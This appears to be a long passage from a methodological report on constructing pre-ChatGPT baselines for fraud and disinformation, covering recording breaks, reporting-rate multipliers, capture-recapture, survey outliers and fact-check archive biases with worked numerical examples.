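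That limitation is more serious for fraud. Double coding measures a change in how officials classify reports but misses a change in who sends them. An analyst could sort 2026 reports to Report Fraud by Action Fraud's old categories, but recoding can't identify which of those victims would have given up halfway through the old form. To measure that effect, the police would have had to keep both systems open for a while and send visitors to one or the other at random. Instead, they redirected everyone to the new service on the same day. The crime survey's managers were more careful in 2015, when they put the new fraud questions to only half the sample at first, which let them test whether the questions changed people's answers about other crimes.

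A link factor also has a margin of error if it comes from a sample. Suppose the new rule only adds cases, and staff check 400 random cases recorded under it and find that 320 also qualify under the old one. That share is 80%, which gives the same factor of 1.25, but the true share could easily be anywhere from 76% to 84%. The factor then lies between about 1.19 and 1.32, and the 60% rise becomes a rise of between 52% and 68%.

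Choosing the wrong level of detail can cause larger errors than sampling. The example above may combine two kinds of fraud, only one of which is affected by the new rule.

| | Card fraud | Scams | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap year, old rule | 6,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Overlap year, new rule | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Link factor | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Earlier year, old rule | 5,500 | 500 | 6,000 |
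| Earlier year, converted by type | 5,500 | 1,000 | 6,500 |

Scams made up a smaller share of the total in the earlier year, so the converted figure is 6,500 rather than 7,500, and the later 12,000 is a rise of 85%. The overall factor of 1.25 was correct only for years with the same mix as the year in which the agency measured it. This is why the mortality statisticians publish a ratio for each cause of death, and it is also a reason to be wary of applying a factor far from its overlap year. In a small British example, the Home Office uses a factor from Cifas to convert UK Finance's fraud data, which cover the whole United Kingdom, to England and Wales. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation, the Home Office had not asked for a new factor since 2021. The regulator thinks the value is unlikely to change much from year to year but still recommends regular updates.

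### Rereading the old reports

An analyst who has the text of the old reports can reread and classify them without a link factor, even for categories that did not exist at the time. About a quarter of the offences that Action Fraud recorded in the 13 months to March 2025 were classed as "other fraud", although the counting rules list 62 categories. The Office for Statistics Regulation cites research by Correia (2022), who read reports in this residual category from Welsh police forces. The most common type was courier fraud, in which a caller claims to be a police officer or bank official. It made up 36% of the crimes Correia coded, but the counting rules have no category for it.

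Voice cloning could plausibly make courier fraud easier, so a pre-AI baseline for it would be useful, but analysts can build one only from the text of the reports. If the Welsh share held for the whole country, courier fraud would be about 9% of all offences recorded through Action Fraud. The police also have a team that moves cases out of "other fraud" by hand where it can. An analyst would need to know whether the team worked as thoroughly in 2019 as in 2024, or else start from the original reports.

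The analyst can label a sample by hand and let software code the rest, as Chadalavada and colleagues did with the CFPB narratives. Before labeling, the analyst should mix reports from all the years and hide the dates. Otherwise someone who expects more AI-assisted fraud in 2025 will be inclined to see it there.

Rereading old reports can't recover details that nobody recorded. During the pandemic, Action Fraud couldn't ask victims whether their cases were related to COVID-19, because its system was so difficult to change. Similarly, a report from 2018 may not mention how the caller sounded, because no one asked. Newer forms often collect more detail, which gives the coder more chances to find the features that the definition requires. The same crime is therefore more likely to qualify in the later year, and reports that victims write with a chatbot's help may add to this effect. One safeguard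 is to use only features that the old form also covered, although this discards the best of the new data.

### Estimating the jump with a model

Often there is no overlap and no text, only monthly totals with a jump in them. The analyst can then estimate the size of the jump with a time-series model that includes a level shift:

log N(t) = a + bt + cS(t) + error

N(t) is the number of reports in month t, a is the starting level, and b is the underlying monthly growth. S(t) is 0 before the agency changed its system and 1 from then on, so c measures how far the series jumped at the change, apart from its trend. Because the model uses logarithms, the link factor is e^c. If c is 0.22, the factor is about 1.25, and the analyst multiplies the counts for all earlier months by it.

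Grosz and Raval (2025), in *Amplifying Consumers’ Voice*, measured a jump of this kind when the FTC redesigned its complaint website in 2020. They used a regression discontinuity, which is closely related to the level-shift model and compares complaints just before the change with those just after it. The redesign raised completed complaints by 28%, mostly because a larger share of visitors finished the form, and much less because more people visited. This is good evidence that the jump was a recording effect, since a real wave of fraud would have brought more people to the site.

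The size of the correction is less certain. An earlier draft, *Hassle Costs and Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2023), put the increase at 40% rather than 28%. Adjusting 10,000 complaints from 2019 would therefore give either 12,800 or 14,000. Both factors apply only to complaints made through the FTC's website. If website complaints made up 40% of a larger database, a 28% increase in them would raise the total by about 11%, and scaling the whole database by 1.28 would hide real growth.

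Different kinds of complaint may also need different correction factors. In the draft, the extra complaints that the redesign brought in were less likely to mention a loss, so a factor of 1.28 would be too high for a series of loss reports. According to the FTC's report on older consumers, the redesign raised reports from older adults the most, and fewer people left out their age afterwards. These changes may account for part of any surge in elderly victims between 2019 and 2021. The redesign came two years before ChatGPT, so the correction is needed for a 2019 baseline but not a 2021 one.

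A single step also misrepresents some changes. The police are replacing Action Fraud over five years and do not plan to introduce all the changes at once. They will probably gain the ability to match reports against those from Cifas and UK Finance, and if they then remove the duplicates, the count will fall. A model with a single step in December 2025 would combine the effects of these changes into one estimate that describes none of them accurately.

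### When fraud rises at the same moment

All these methods can remove a real rise in fraud along with a rise caused by changes in recording, and the level-shift model is the most vulnerable to this error. Suppose an agency that receives 1,000 reports a month launches a better form, which increases reporting by 25%. In the same month, criminals start using a new tool that increases fraud by 20%. Reports rise to 1,000 × 1.25 × 1.20, or 1,500. The model attributes the whole 50% jump to the form, because the form is the only change it includes. The analyst then scales the earlier months up to 1,500 and reports that fraud has not changed.

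To separate the effect of a new form from a real rise in fraud in the same month, the analyst needs a second series that the form could not have affected. More months of data from the same agency won't help, since both causes have the same timing. If the agency's count rose 50% that month and the banks' own fraud figures rose 20%, dividing 1.50 by 1.20 gives 1.25, so the form accounts for a 25% increase.

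Climate scientists depend on this kind of comparison. When a weather station moves from a town to an airfield, or gets a new thermometer, its readings may jump for reasons unrelated to the climate. Removing these jumps is called homogenisation. Scientists subtract the readings of neighbouring stations from the station's own, which cancels out anything that affects them all alike, such as a warm year. If a station has always read 0.5°C above its neighbours and suddenly reads 0.1°C below them, something changed at the station, and the scientists add 0.6°C to its later readings or subtract it from the earlier ones. The corrected record still shows real warming because the neighbours recorded it too.

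Comparing a station with its neighbours works less well if they all change together. In the 1980s the US weather service replaced the glass thermometers at many of its volunteer stations with electronic ones, which gave daily maximum temperatures roughly 0.4°C lower. Scientists could not detect this shift by comparing stations that had switched at about the same time, so they had to rely on stations that had not yet switched and on old and new instruments running side by side.

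Sea temperature records from 1945 contain a break caused by a change of contributors, much like the ones in Consumer Sentinel. During the war, most of the ships that reported temperatures were American, and their crews generally measured the water drawn in to cool the engines, which tends to read warm. When the war ended, the share of British ships rose sharply. Their crews measured water hauled up in buckets, which cooled on the way. The world's oceans seemed to cool by about 0.3°C within months, and scientists took more than sixty years to trace the drop to the change of ships. The drop coincided with the end of the war, which could have been mistaken for a real cause.

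Fraud researchers have only a few data sources to compare, and these are not very independent. They could check UK Finance's 22% rise in referrals for the year to June 2024 against the 7% rise at Action Fraud or the 1% fall at Cifas, but the three cover different kinds of fraud, so they could diverge even if none had changed its methods. The crime survey is a better check because a new police website does not alter its questions, and the ONS, which publishes it, notes that the regulator's review identified it as the most reliable source on fraud. According to Finextra, the survey showed no statistically significant change in fraud over that year, when the police figures rose 11%. But a survey can miss a modest real rise through sampling error, and this one has no fraud estimates from before 2015.

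When no suitable neighbour exists, the analyst can still calculate limits. In the example of the new form, attributing the whole jump to recording gives zero growth in fraud, and attributing none of it gives 50%. If outside evidence shows that the form raised the recorded count by between 10% and 30%, fraud grew by a factor of between 1.50 ÷ 1.30 and 1.50 ÷ 1.10, or about 15% to 36%. This range is wide, but it includes the true figure of 20%, whereas the level-shift model estimated no growth.

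## Estimating the fraud that nobody reported

Even a consistent series of complaints counts only the people who complained. To estimate the total number of victims, researchers can survey the public, divide the recorded count by an estimated reporting rate, or compare two lists of victims to estimate how many are on neither.

### Surveys from before ChatGPT

The FTC commissioned surveys of consumer fraud in 2003, 2005, 2011–12 and 2017. Interviewers phoned 3,717 adults for the 2017 survey. Anderson (2019), in *Mass-Market Consumer Fraud in the United States*, reports that 15.9% of them had been victims in the previous year, and estimates that there were 40.0 million victims and 61.8 million incidents nationwide. This Anderson is an FTC economist, not the Stanford engineer who dated the deepfake forum. The interviewers asked about 21 kinds of experience without using the word "fraud", and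 Anderson applied rules to decide which answers counted as fraud.

The FTC kept changing these surveys, which makes them hard to use as a single pre-AI series. Consumer Action warned in *FTC Releases Second Fraud Survey* (2007) that new questions made the 2005 survey hard to compare with the first. The 2017 survey added four kinds of fraud, three of which were among the five most common specific frauds. Some or all of the rise in the share of victims, from 13.5% in 2005 to 15.9% in 2017, could therefore come from the longer list.

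The US Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) added fraud questions to its national crime survey in the last three months of 2017, and about 51,200 adults answered them. From these answers, *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021) estimated that 3.0 million people, or 1.25% of adults, had lost money to fraud in the previous year.

The Crime Survey for England and Wales has included fraud since October 2015, so it has seven years of fraud data from before ChatGPT. In 2020 the pandemic forced its interviewers to switch from home visits to phone calls, which could have caused a break in the series. The survey counts the misuse of stolen card details as fraud, while the US Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) treats it as identity theft and measures it separately, so the British and American figures are not comparable.

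### Why the two American figures differ

The FTC figure for 2017 is almost 13 times the BJS figure, although both describe American adults over roughly the same 12 months. The gap is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error is about 0.1 percentage points either way for BJS and a little over one point for the FTC.

Different definitions explain some of the gap between the two surveys. Anderson counted people who lost less than half the weight they expected after buying a product that promised easy weight loss, and people who paid a bill for something they never agreed to buy. Few of these people would say yes to the BJS question about products that never arrived or "turned out to be a SCAM". But Anderson's FTC survey left out investment fraud, romance fraud and calls from fake grandchildren, all of which BJS included.

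Morgan calculated the BJS figure under five definitions. The strictest gives 0.78% and counts only people who had tried to get their money back and, for some kinds of fraud, saw no chance of success. The loosest gives 1.60% and counts everyone who said yes to an opening question, including those who later got their money back. The FTC figure is still ten times the loosest estimate. Narrowing the FTC's definition doesn't close the gap either. Victims of weight-loss fraud made up 2.6% of the FTC's sample, so the FTC figure would be at least 13.3% even if Anderson had left them all out.

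The gap is even wider for single products. The FTC's figure is about fifty times the BJS survey's for both weight-loss products (2.6% versus 0.05%) and computer repair (2.0% versus 0.04%).

The most likely explanation for the gap is that Anderson decided what counted as fraud in the FTC survey, while respondents largely decided in the BJS survey. BJS asked its questions at the end of an interview about crime and introduced them by mentioning people who trick or lie to their victims. Someone who paid $200 to remove a virus that never existed may still believe the repair was genuine. Anderson would count that person, but BJS would probably miss them. The FTC's longer list of questions may also have jogged people's memories. This is still a difference of definition in a broad sense, but nobody can say how much of the gap it explains without asking the same people both sets of questions.

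Victims may also be more willing than other people to answer a survey about fraud. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016) shows that for a rare crime this inflates the estimate almost in proportion, so if victims are five times as likely to take part, the estimate is nearly five times the true rate. But raising 1.25% to 15.9% would require victims to be about 15 times as likely to take part, which is hard to believe.

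Some victims also conceal the fraud from researchers. *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting* (Houtti, Roy and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which only about half of known fraud victims admitted they had been defrauded. Doubling the BJS figure to allow for this gives 2.5%, still far below the FTC figure.

Either survey could serve as a baseline if a later survey asked the same questions. Comparing results from different surveys can produce almost any trend. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) cites a 2024 poll by IPX1031, a financial services company, in which 30% of Americans said they had fallen victim in the past year. That is 24 times the BJS figure for 2017, but less than twice the FTC's.

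### From $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion

If researchers know the reporting rate, they can estimate total losses by dividing reported losses by it. At a rate of 5%, for example, they multiply by 20.

The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) estimates unreported fraud for 2024 using reporting rates from a study by the economist Raval. He took the victim records from nine FTC cases against companies and looked for the same people in Consumer Sentinel. This is better than asking people whether they complained, because it doesn't depend on their memory or candour. In cases with an average loss below $1,000, 2.0% of victims had complained, compared with 6.7% in cases with a higher average loss. But none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, and losses of that size make up 93% of the money reported lost in Sentinel.

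The FTC therefore made two estimates. For the higher one, it assumed that the 6.7% figure also applied to losses of $10,000 or more. For the lower one, it assumed that everyone who lost that much had reported it. The table shows both calculations for people aged 60 and over.

| Size of loss | Reported losses, all ages | Share from people aged 60+ | Estimate for 60+, higher | Estimate for 60+, lower |
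|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | 22% | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | 28% | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | 43% | $75.7 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Total | $12.7 billion | | $80.7 billion | $10.1 billion |

(The FTC's own higher total is $81.5 billion. The difference comes from rounding in the published inputs.)

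The whole difference between the two estimates comes from losses of $10,000 or more. Older adults reported about $5.1 billion of these losses, including a share of the reports that gave no age. The FTC leaves that sum unchanged in the lower estimate and multiplies it by 15 in the higher one. If one in five of these dollars was reported to Sentinel, the total for older adults would be about $30 billion, and if half were, it would be about $15 billion.

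The lower estimate is certainly too low, since some people who lose $10,000 tell nobody. The higher one is probably too high, because people report large losses more often than small ones. Both Raval's two rates and the BJS survey show this pattern. Only 14% of the victims in the survey told the police, but they had lost $1.46 billion, or 45% of the $3.25 billion total. The margin of error on that 45% is wide, from roughly 27% to 63%, and the survey measured reports to the police, not entries in Sentinel. Even so, it suggests that the authorities hear about a much larger share of the money than of the victims.

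For all ages, the same two assumptions give $31.3 billion and $195.9 billion. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* gives only the higher estimate, saying that the true cost for 2024 could be "as high as $195.9 billion".

### What a constant multiplier leaves out

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates total losses using a single reporting rate, the 14% of victims in BJS data who told the police. For 2024, it divided the $16.6 billion in losses reported to IC3 by that rate and got $119 billion. Its *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) repeats the calculation for 2025 with $20.8 billion in reported losses.

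The 14% is a share of victims, but the Consumer Federation applies it to money. It acknowledges this and says no established national estimate exists for the share of money. But the BJS report the 14% comes from also contains the figures behind the 45%, which would put 2025 losses at about $46 billion instead of $148 billion. The $46 billion could be too low, because some victims who tell their local police never file a complaint with IC3. IC3 also takes complaints from businesses, which the BJS survey did not cover.

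The Consumer Federation of America calls its $119 billion estimate for 2024 a "floor", but its own check with a 20% reporting rate gives $83 billion. It also cites a Pew Research Center poll in which 26% of people who had lost money to an online scam contacted the police. Using that rate would give $64 billion, while using the 2.6% who told a government agency in the FTC's survey research would give $638 billion. An official estimate might settle on one method, but the FBI disagreed with the GAO's recommendations on developing a government-wide estimate and a definition of scams, according to testimony by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

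Whatever the right level, the Consumer Federation's method cannot show a trend. It says that losses rose by 25.8% from 2024 to 2025, but it multiplied both years by about 7.1, and the multiplier cancels out:

(7.1 × reported losses in 2025) ÷ (7.1 × reported losses in 2024) = reported losses in 2025 ÷ reported losses in 2024

The 25.8% is therefore only the rise in losses reported to IC3. If the share of losses that victims reported had risen from 14% to 17.5%, actual losses would have been about $119 billion in both years.

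The FTC's higher estimates similarly rose 43%, from $137.4 billion for 2022 to $195.9 billion for 2024, while reported losses rose 42%, from $9 billion to $12.8 billion. A reader could easily mistake the two series for independent evidence of the same increase.

The Consumer Federation also estimates that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion in 2025, which is the FBI's $893 million multiplied by 7.1. A survey from 2017 can't show how many victims failed to report AI-enabled fraud in 2025.

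A multiplier helps with the trend only if researchers measure the reporting rate separately in each period. They could ask victims in each period the same questions about whether they reported the fraud, or repeat Raval's matching with newer cases. Surveys are likely to overstate the reporting rate, because people who hide a fraud from an interviewer probably hid it from the police too. If half of all victims don't mention the fraud in the survey, and none of those victims reported it, a measured rate of 14% means a true rate of 7%. This would distort the trend only if victims became more or less willing to tell interviewers about fraud.

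### Victims who appear on two lists

Capture–recapture estimates the number of unreported victims without surveying anyone. Biologists developed the method to count animals. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, tag them and put them back, then make a second catch and count how many have tags.

Suppose a police force has a list of 2,000 people who reported a fraud last year, a bank has a list of 1,000, and 100 names appear on both. The police list contains 100 of the bank's 1,000 victims, or 10%. If it also contains 10% of all victims, there must be 20,000:

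total victims = (first list × second list) ÷ names on both = (2,000 × 1,000) ÷ 100 = 20,000

The two lists hold 2,900 different people, so 17,100 victims are on neither. The estimated total is sensitive to the size of the overlap. It would be 25,000 with 80 shared names and about 16,700 with 120, and a difference of 20 names could easily arise by chance.

The method assumes that both lists cover the same group of victims, over the same period and under the same definition of fraud. It also assumes that every name belongs to a real victim and that the researcher matches the names correctly. If the police have "Jon Smith" and the bank has "Jonathan Smith", the researcher may miss a match, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

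The lists must also be independent, meaning that being on one makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other. If the bank tells its customers to call the police, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low; 200 shared names would give an estimate of 10,000. If people who have told their bank see no point in telling the police, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high; 50 shared names would give an estimate of 40,000.

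Lists can be dependent even when the two organisations have no contact. Suppose there are 20,000 victims, and 2,000 of them suffered large losses. Half of these 2,000 go to the police and a quarter go to the bank, which puts 1,000 on the police list and 500 on the bank's, half the names on each. If each person's two decisions are independent, 250 of them will be on both lists. The other 18,000 victims seldom report to either, and only about 28 will be on both. The total overlap is then 278, and the formula gives about 7,200 victims, just over a third of the true number. Applying the formula separately to large and small losses and adding the results would give the correct total of 20,000.

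For fraud, this kind of dependence is probably the most common, because people with large losses have more reason to report them to more than one organization. An estimate from two lists is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. With a third list, researchers could estimate how strongly some of the lists depend on each other.

The American databases need particular care because IC3 can forward a complaint to Sentinel, which puts a victim who reported only once on both lists. Researchers must remove forwarded complaints before counting the overlap. Only law enforcement agencies have the names, and the FTC deletes old reports, so little time is left to do this for the pre-AI period.

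### When a few answers decide the total

Surveys are much worse at measuring losses than at counting victims. Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley point out that if a survey of 1,000 people represents 200 million adults, each respondent stands for 200,000. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the estimated national loss, whether the claim is true, exaggerated or a typing error.

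In the FTC's 2006 survey of identity theft, the researchers discarded two answers out of nearly 5,000. One was a claim of $999,999 for "theft of intellectual property". Keeping both would have raised the national estimate by $37.3 billion, to more than three times the published $15.6 billion.

Errors in the losses that survey respondents report don't cancel out. Someone who lost $200 can understate the loss by at most $200 but can overstate it by any amount, so a large error almost always makes the total too high. Even if every answer were accurate, the total would be unstable, because a few victims bear most of the losses and a survey may happen to reach three of them or none. The FTC's estimates of identity theft losses went from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008. Many people would attribute a rise like the one after 2006 to AI if it followed the release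 of ChatGPT.

Florêncio and Herley suggest dividing a survey's average loss by its median loss and treating a high ratio as a warning sign. For American household wealth, which is very unequally distributed, the ratio is about 4. In the BJS fraud survey, the average loss was $1,090 and the median was $200, a ratio of more than 5. They would not trust a loss total from a survey with a ratio this high unless the survey were extremely large.

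The simplest remedy is to count victims. In the BJS survey, the margin of error was about 9% either way for the number of victims and 33% for the money they lost. If a later survey were equally precise, the number of victims would have to rise by about 15% for the increase to be distinguishable from chance, and losses by about 60%.

Researchers can also report the median loss, leave out the largest claims, or cap them at some limit. If five victims lose $100, $200, $200, $300 and $50,000, the average is $10,160 but the median is $200, and it would still be $200 if someone had added a zero to the largest claim by mistake. For the same reason, the median would miss a real increase in very large losses. Among older adults who reported a loss to Sentinel in 2024, 5% had lost more than $100,000, and they accounted for 68% of the money. A baseline should therefore include the median and some measure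 of the largest losses, preferably from bank records, where an investigator can check the amounts.

Another remedy is to sample the extremes separately. The US Survey of Consumer Finances, which measures household wealth, included interviews with 3,824 ordinary households and 438 from two very wealthy groups. Fraud researchers would find this harder to copy because their only list of people likely to have lost very large sums is the complaint files that a fraud survey is supposed to check.

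Counting victims is less reliable for rare frauds. Florêncio and Herley point out that if 1% of people are victims and another 1% invent stories, about half the reported cases could be false. A survey may also find too few real cases to support a precise estimate. Morgan estimates that 45,440 Americans lost money in 2017 to someone posing as a family member, the kind of scam that voice cloning makes more convincing. Although 51,200 people took part in the survey, this estimate comes from ten or fewer of them, and the true figure could be from about 11,000 to 80,000. If a later survey of the same size found twice as many victims, the difference could still be due to chance.

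## Rebuilding a baseline for disinformation from archived content

Unlike fraud, disinformation has no old series of complaints for researchers to correct. A fraud victim has a loss to report, but someone who believes a false story about a candidate usually doesn't know it is false, has lost no money and has no agency to complain to.

Archives rarely show whether false content is disinformation or misinformation. *(Generative) AI and Disinformation* (Farooq and de Vreese, 2025) uses "disinformation" for false information that someone creates to mislead and cause harm, and "misinformation" for false information that people may spread harmlessly or for unknown reasons. A saved copy of a doctored photograph looks the same whether the forger posted it (disinformation) or someone who believed it passed it on (misinformation). Most of the studies below therefore measure both kinds of false content.

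### Three rates that need different archives

"More disinformation" could mean a rise in any of three rates:

- **The share of content that is false.** Measuring this takes a random sample of everything people posted in a period, including the posts that nobody read.
- **The share of people's exposure that is false.** This takes records of what people saw, usually from a panel whose members let a company log their viewing and browsing.
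- **The number of organised campaigns active in a period.** This takes the files of the investigators who look for them.

In a hypothetical example of how far the three can diverge, four campaigns on a platform adopt a tool that writes 10,000 extra false posts. Hardly anyone follows the accounts, so each new post gets two views.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 100,000 | 110,000 |
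| False posts | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Share of content that is false | 2% | 11% |
| All views | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Views of false posts | 100,000 | 120,000 |
| Share of exposure that is false | 1% | 1.2% |
| Organised campaigns | 4 | 4 |

One analyst could truthfully report that the false share of content had risen more than fivefold, and another that people's exposure had barely changed. Such a gap is quite likely in practice, because generative AI makes content cheaper to produce but doesn't give people more time to read it. A later figure for either rate can therefore be judged only against a baseline for the same rate.

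### What people saw before ChatGPT

The best pre-AI evidence on disinformation is about exposure. In *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020) estimated how Americans spent their media time from January 2016 to December 2018. They combined a television panel of about 100,000 people with a panel of computer and phone users. They used a third panel, of web users, to help estimate how much news people saw on social media and search pages without clicking. They defined fake news as anything from 98 websites that researchers, fact-checkers or journalists had identified as sources of fake, deceptive, low-quality or hyperpartisan news.

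Americans spent about 460 minutes a day on media, about 400 of them on things other than news. Fake news took up 0.15% of the total, or roughly 41 seconds a day. That was about 1% of the time people spent on news, most of which was television, and equal to about 7% of the 9.7 minutes they spent on online news. An analyst who compared the 0.15% with a later study's figure for fake news as a share of online news would find an enormous increase that came entirely from changing the denominator.

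The estimate has errors in both directions. The list of websites included partisan outlets such as Breitbart, which makes the figure too high if "fake" means fabricated. But Allen and colleagues classified whole websites rather than stories, so they missed false claims from generally reliable outlets and false posts that didn't link to any site. The second gap has become more serious, because AI-generated pictures on Facebook usually have no link, and the same method would miss most of them today.

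In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to voter registration records. They sampled tweets posted between 1 August and 6 December 2016 by everyone those people followed, to see which political links had reached each person's feed. Of these links, 5.0% were to fake news sources.

The typical user saw much less. Excluding the most extreme accounts, Grinberg and colleagues found that fake sources supplied an average of 1.18% of the political links in a person's feed. Assuming people saw one in twenty of the tweets in their feeds, the average person saw about ten fake-news links in the last month of the campaign. The 5.0% figure is higher because 1% of the panel accounted for 80% of the exposure.

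In a panel of this size, 1% is 164 people. If half of them had not been sampled, measured exposure to fake news would have dropped by about 40%. As with fraud losses, it is best to report the typical person and the extremes separately. The result also depends on how strict the list of sites is. Sites that published almost nothing but fabrications accounted for 0.7% of exposures, and the rest of the 5.0% came from sites with flawed or doubtful editorial standards.

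These are good anchor points, but they cover 2016 and 2016–2018, which leaves a gap of about four years before ChatGPT, including the pandemic. A later study cannot simply reuse the old lists of websites, because fake news sites close and reopen under other names. An old list would catch fewer of them each year and show a decline regardless of the actual trend. Researchers would have to draw up a new list using the old rules, and ideally test both lists on data from the same year.

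### What fact-checkers leave behind

Panel companies did not log which pictures were false, so the largest surviving record of false pictures is the work of fact-checkers. In 2016 fact-checkers began to use ClaimReview, a tag in a web page's code that lets search engines and apps find fact checks. *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) used this tag to collect 135,838 English-language fact checks, which 83 trained raters classified. The raters recorded whether each false claim relied on an image, a video or a sound recording, and how someone had made the image misleading. They accepted the fact-checkers' verdicts rather than judging the claims themselves.

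About 80% of the recent claims relied on some form of media. The most common way to mislead with an image was to put a false caption on a picture, often a genuine one, which required no editing. This was still true when data collection ended in November 2023. AI-generated images were a tiny fraction of the altered or fabricated pictures until about the start of 2023, but by November they were nearly as common as conventionally edited photos.

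Fact-checked images provide the clearest pre-AI baseline for any form of disinformation. The press had warned about deepfakes since the late 2010s, but fact-checkers found hardly any AI images before 2023, so a cut-off of November 2022 works well for still images. Dufour and colleagues also found no increase in the share of false claims that relied on images when AI images appeared. This is consistent with AI images partly replacing older fakes, though video was growing at the same time and could have hidden a modest increase.

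The archive records only what fact-checkers chose to check and had the staff to check. This selection can distort the trend just as a changing reporting rate can distort a fraud series. Suppose that in 2022 there are 500 false AI images and fact-checkers check one in 100, which produces five fact checks. In 2023 there are 1,000 such images, and because AI is getting more attention, fact-checkers check three in 100, which produces 30 fact checks. The number of fact checks has risen sixfold, while the number of false images has only doubled.

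Dufour and colleagues partly measured fact-checkers' attention with a "Hype Index", the average number of separate fact checks each image received. For AI images, the index rose sharply in early 2023, around when a fake picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral, then quickly fell back to about the level for other altered images. Their trends count each image only once, so repeated fact checks did not inflate the rise in fact-checked AI images. But fact-checkers who were unusually keen to write about the Pope's jacket were probably also more likely to pick an obscure AI image over an obscure false caption, and counting each image once can't correct for that. Dufour and colleagues accept that the rise reflects both more AI images and more attention to them.

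The share of fact-checks that involve AI is a more reliable measure than the number. If a fact-checking organisation loses half its staff and cuts back equally on everything, the number halves but the share stays the same. The share becomes misleading only when fact-checkers change what they prefer to check.

### Closures and the end of a tag

Both capacity and preferences have been changing since 2025. Meta announced that January that it was replacing fact-checkers with notes written by users (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2025), and Google later stopped funding the Australian service AAP FactCheck. The British organisation Full Fact (2025), which wrote 5,441 of the fact checks in Dufour's collection, reported that it had received over £1 million from Google in the previous year and that all of this support had ended or was not being renewed.

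The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) found 437 active fact-checking projects, down 6% from a peak of 464 in 2024. The number of projects is a poor guide to the number of fact checks, because ten of the 166 websites in Dufour's collection supplied 58% of it. The closure of one large publisher could therefore matter more than the closure of twenty small ones. The Washington Post's Fact Checker column is among the losses. The lab says the paper abandoned it after almost 20 years, once its author had taken a buyout.

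Fact-checkers have also changed which subjects they cover. In February 2026, 141 organisations answered the survey for the International Fact-Checking Network's *2026 State of Fact Checkers* (2026). Coverage had declined in every topic category since the year before, most steeply for climate science and historical claims. A drop in fact-checked climate falsehoods between 2022 and 2025 would therefore be weak evidence that fewer such falsehoods were circulating.

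In June 2025 Google announced that its search engine would stop showing results based on the ClaimReview tag. The tag's code is open, and any other search engine or AI application can still use it (Poynter, 2025), but fact-checkers have lost one of their main reasons for adding it. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025) found about 6% fewer tagged fact checks than in 2024. That fall probably reflects less fact-checking, because the census came out in the same month as Google's announcement. A later fall could equally mean that fact-checkers were publishing as much as before but had stopped adding the tag.

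As with complaint databases, an analyst can use only contributors that published throughout the period, such as Snopes and PolitiFact, which together supplied 22% of Dufour's collection. The analyst can gather their articles directly from their websites, whether or not the articles carry the tag, and then compare the AI share within each topic rather than the overall count. This won't help if these contributors have changed their habits, which the survey suggests many have.

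### Deleted posts and survivor bias

Fact checks last fairly well. Dufour's raters found only 633 that had disappeared, fewer than one in 200. The posts that the fact checks describe are much more likely to disappear, because platforms take down false content and users delete it. Dufour and colleagues checked the same links at different stages of the project and found that the loss was fastest just after a fact check came out, then slowed, then gradually sped up again. They expect the more harmful posts to disappear first. Many fact-checkers, but not all, save copies on archive sites. The Duke Reporters' Lab released a tool for saving social media posts in December 2024, too late to save pre-AI posts that had already disappeared.

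Posts that are still online have also become harder to collect. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data in 2023. Its rules had generally let researchers share only the ID numbers of the tweets they studied, so anyone rechecking an old study must now pay to fetch the tweets again, and can't fetch the deleted ones. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers had used to search public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open only to approved researchers from universities and non-profit organisations. European Union law requires platforms to give researchers access to public data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to do so.

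Web archives are also losing access to some content. Reddit said in August 2025 that it would block the Internet Archive, the non-profit behind the Wayback Machine, from saving most of its pages, because AI companies were taking Reddit's content from the archive. This affects the baseline less than the later material, because copies from before 2023 remain but researchers will have fewer from 2026 to compare with them.

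An archive that has lost a larger share of its false posts than of its other posts gives a baseline that is too low. Suppose people wrote 100,000 posts in 2019 and 1,000 of them, or 1%, were false. By 2026 the platform has removed 60% of the false posts, and users have deleted 10% of the other 99,000. Only about 0.45% of the remaining posts are false.

| | False posts | Other posts | Share false |
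|---|---|---|---|
| Written in 2019 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1.0% |
| Still online in 2026 | 400 | 89,100 | 0.45% |

If 1% of posts were false in 2019 and 1% are false this week, the false share hasn't changed. But if removals have cut the false share of the surviving 2019 posts to below 0.5%, a researcher who compares them with this week's posts will conclude that it has more than doubled. The old posts have had seven years to be removed, while the new ones have had a few days. Like presentist bias, this survivor bias makes the false share appear to grow, but it does so through the loss of old records.

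If the survival rates are known, the correction is easy, since dividing 400 by 0.4 and 89,100 by 0.9 gives the original 1,000 and 99,000. To measure the rates, a researcher needs a list of posts, compiled at the time, that records which were false, and can then check how many are still there. Old research datasets are valuable as sources of such lists, even when their original questions no longer interest anyone. Without a list, a researcher does better to compare posts archived at the same age, for instance by using only copies archived within a week of posting in both 2019 and 2026.

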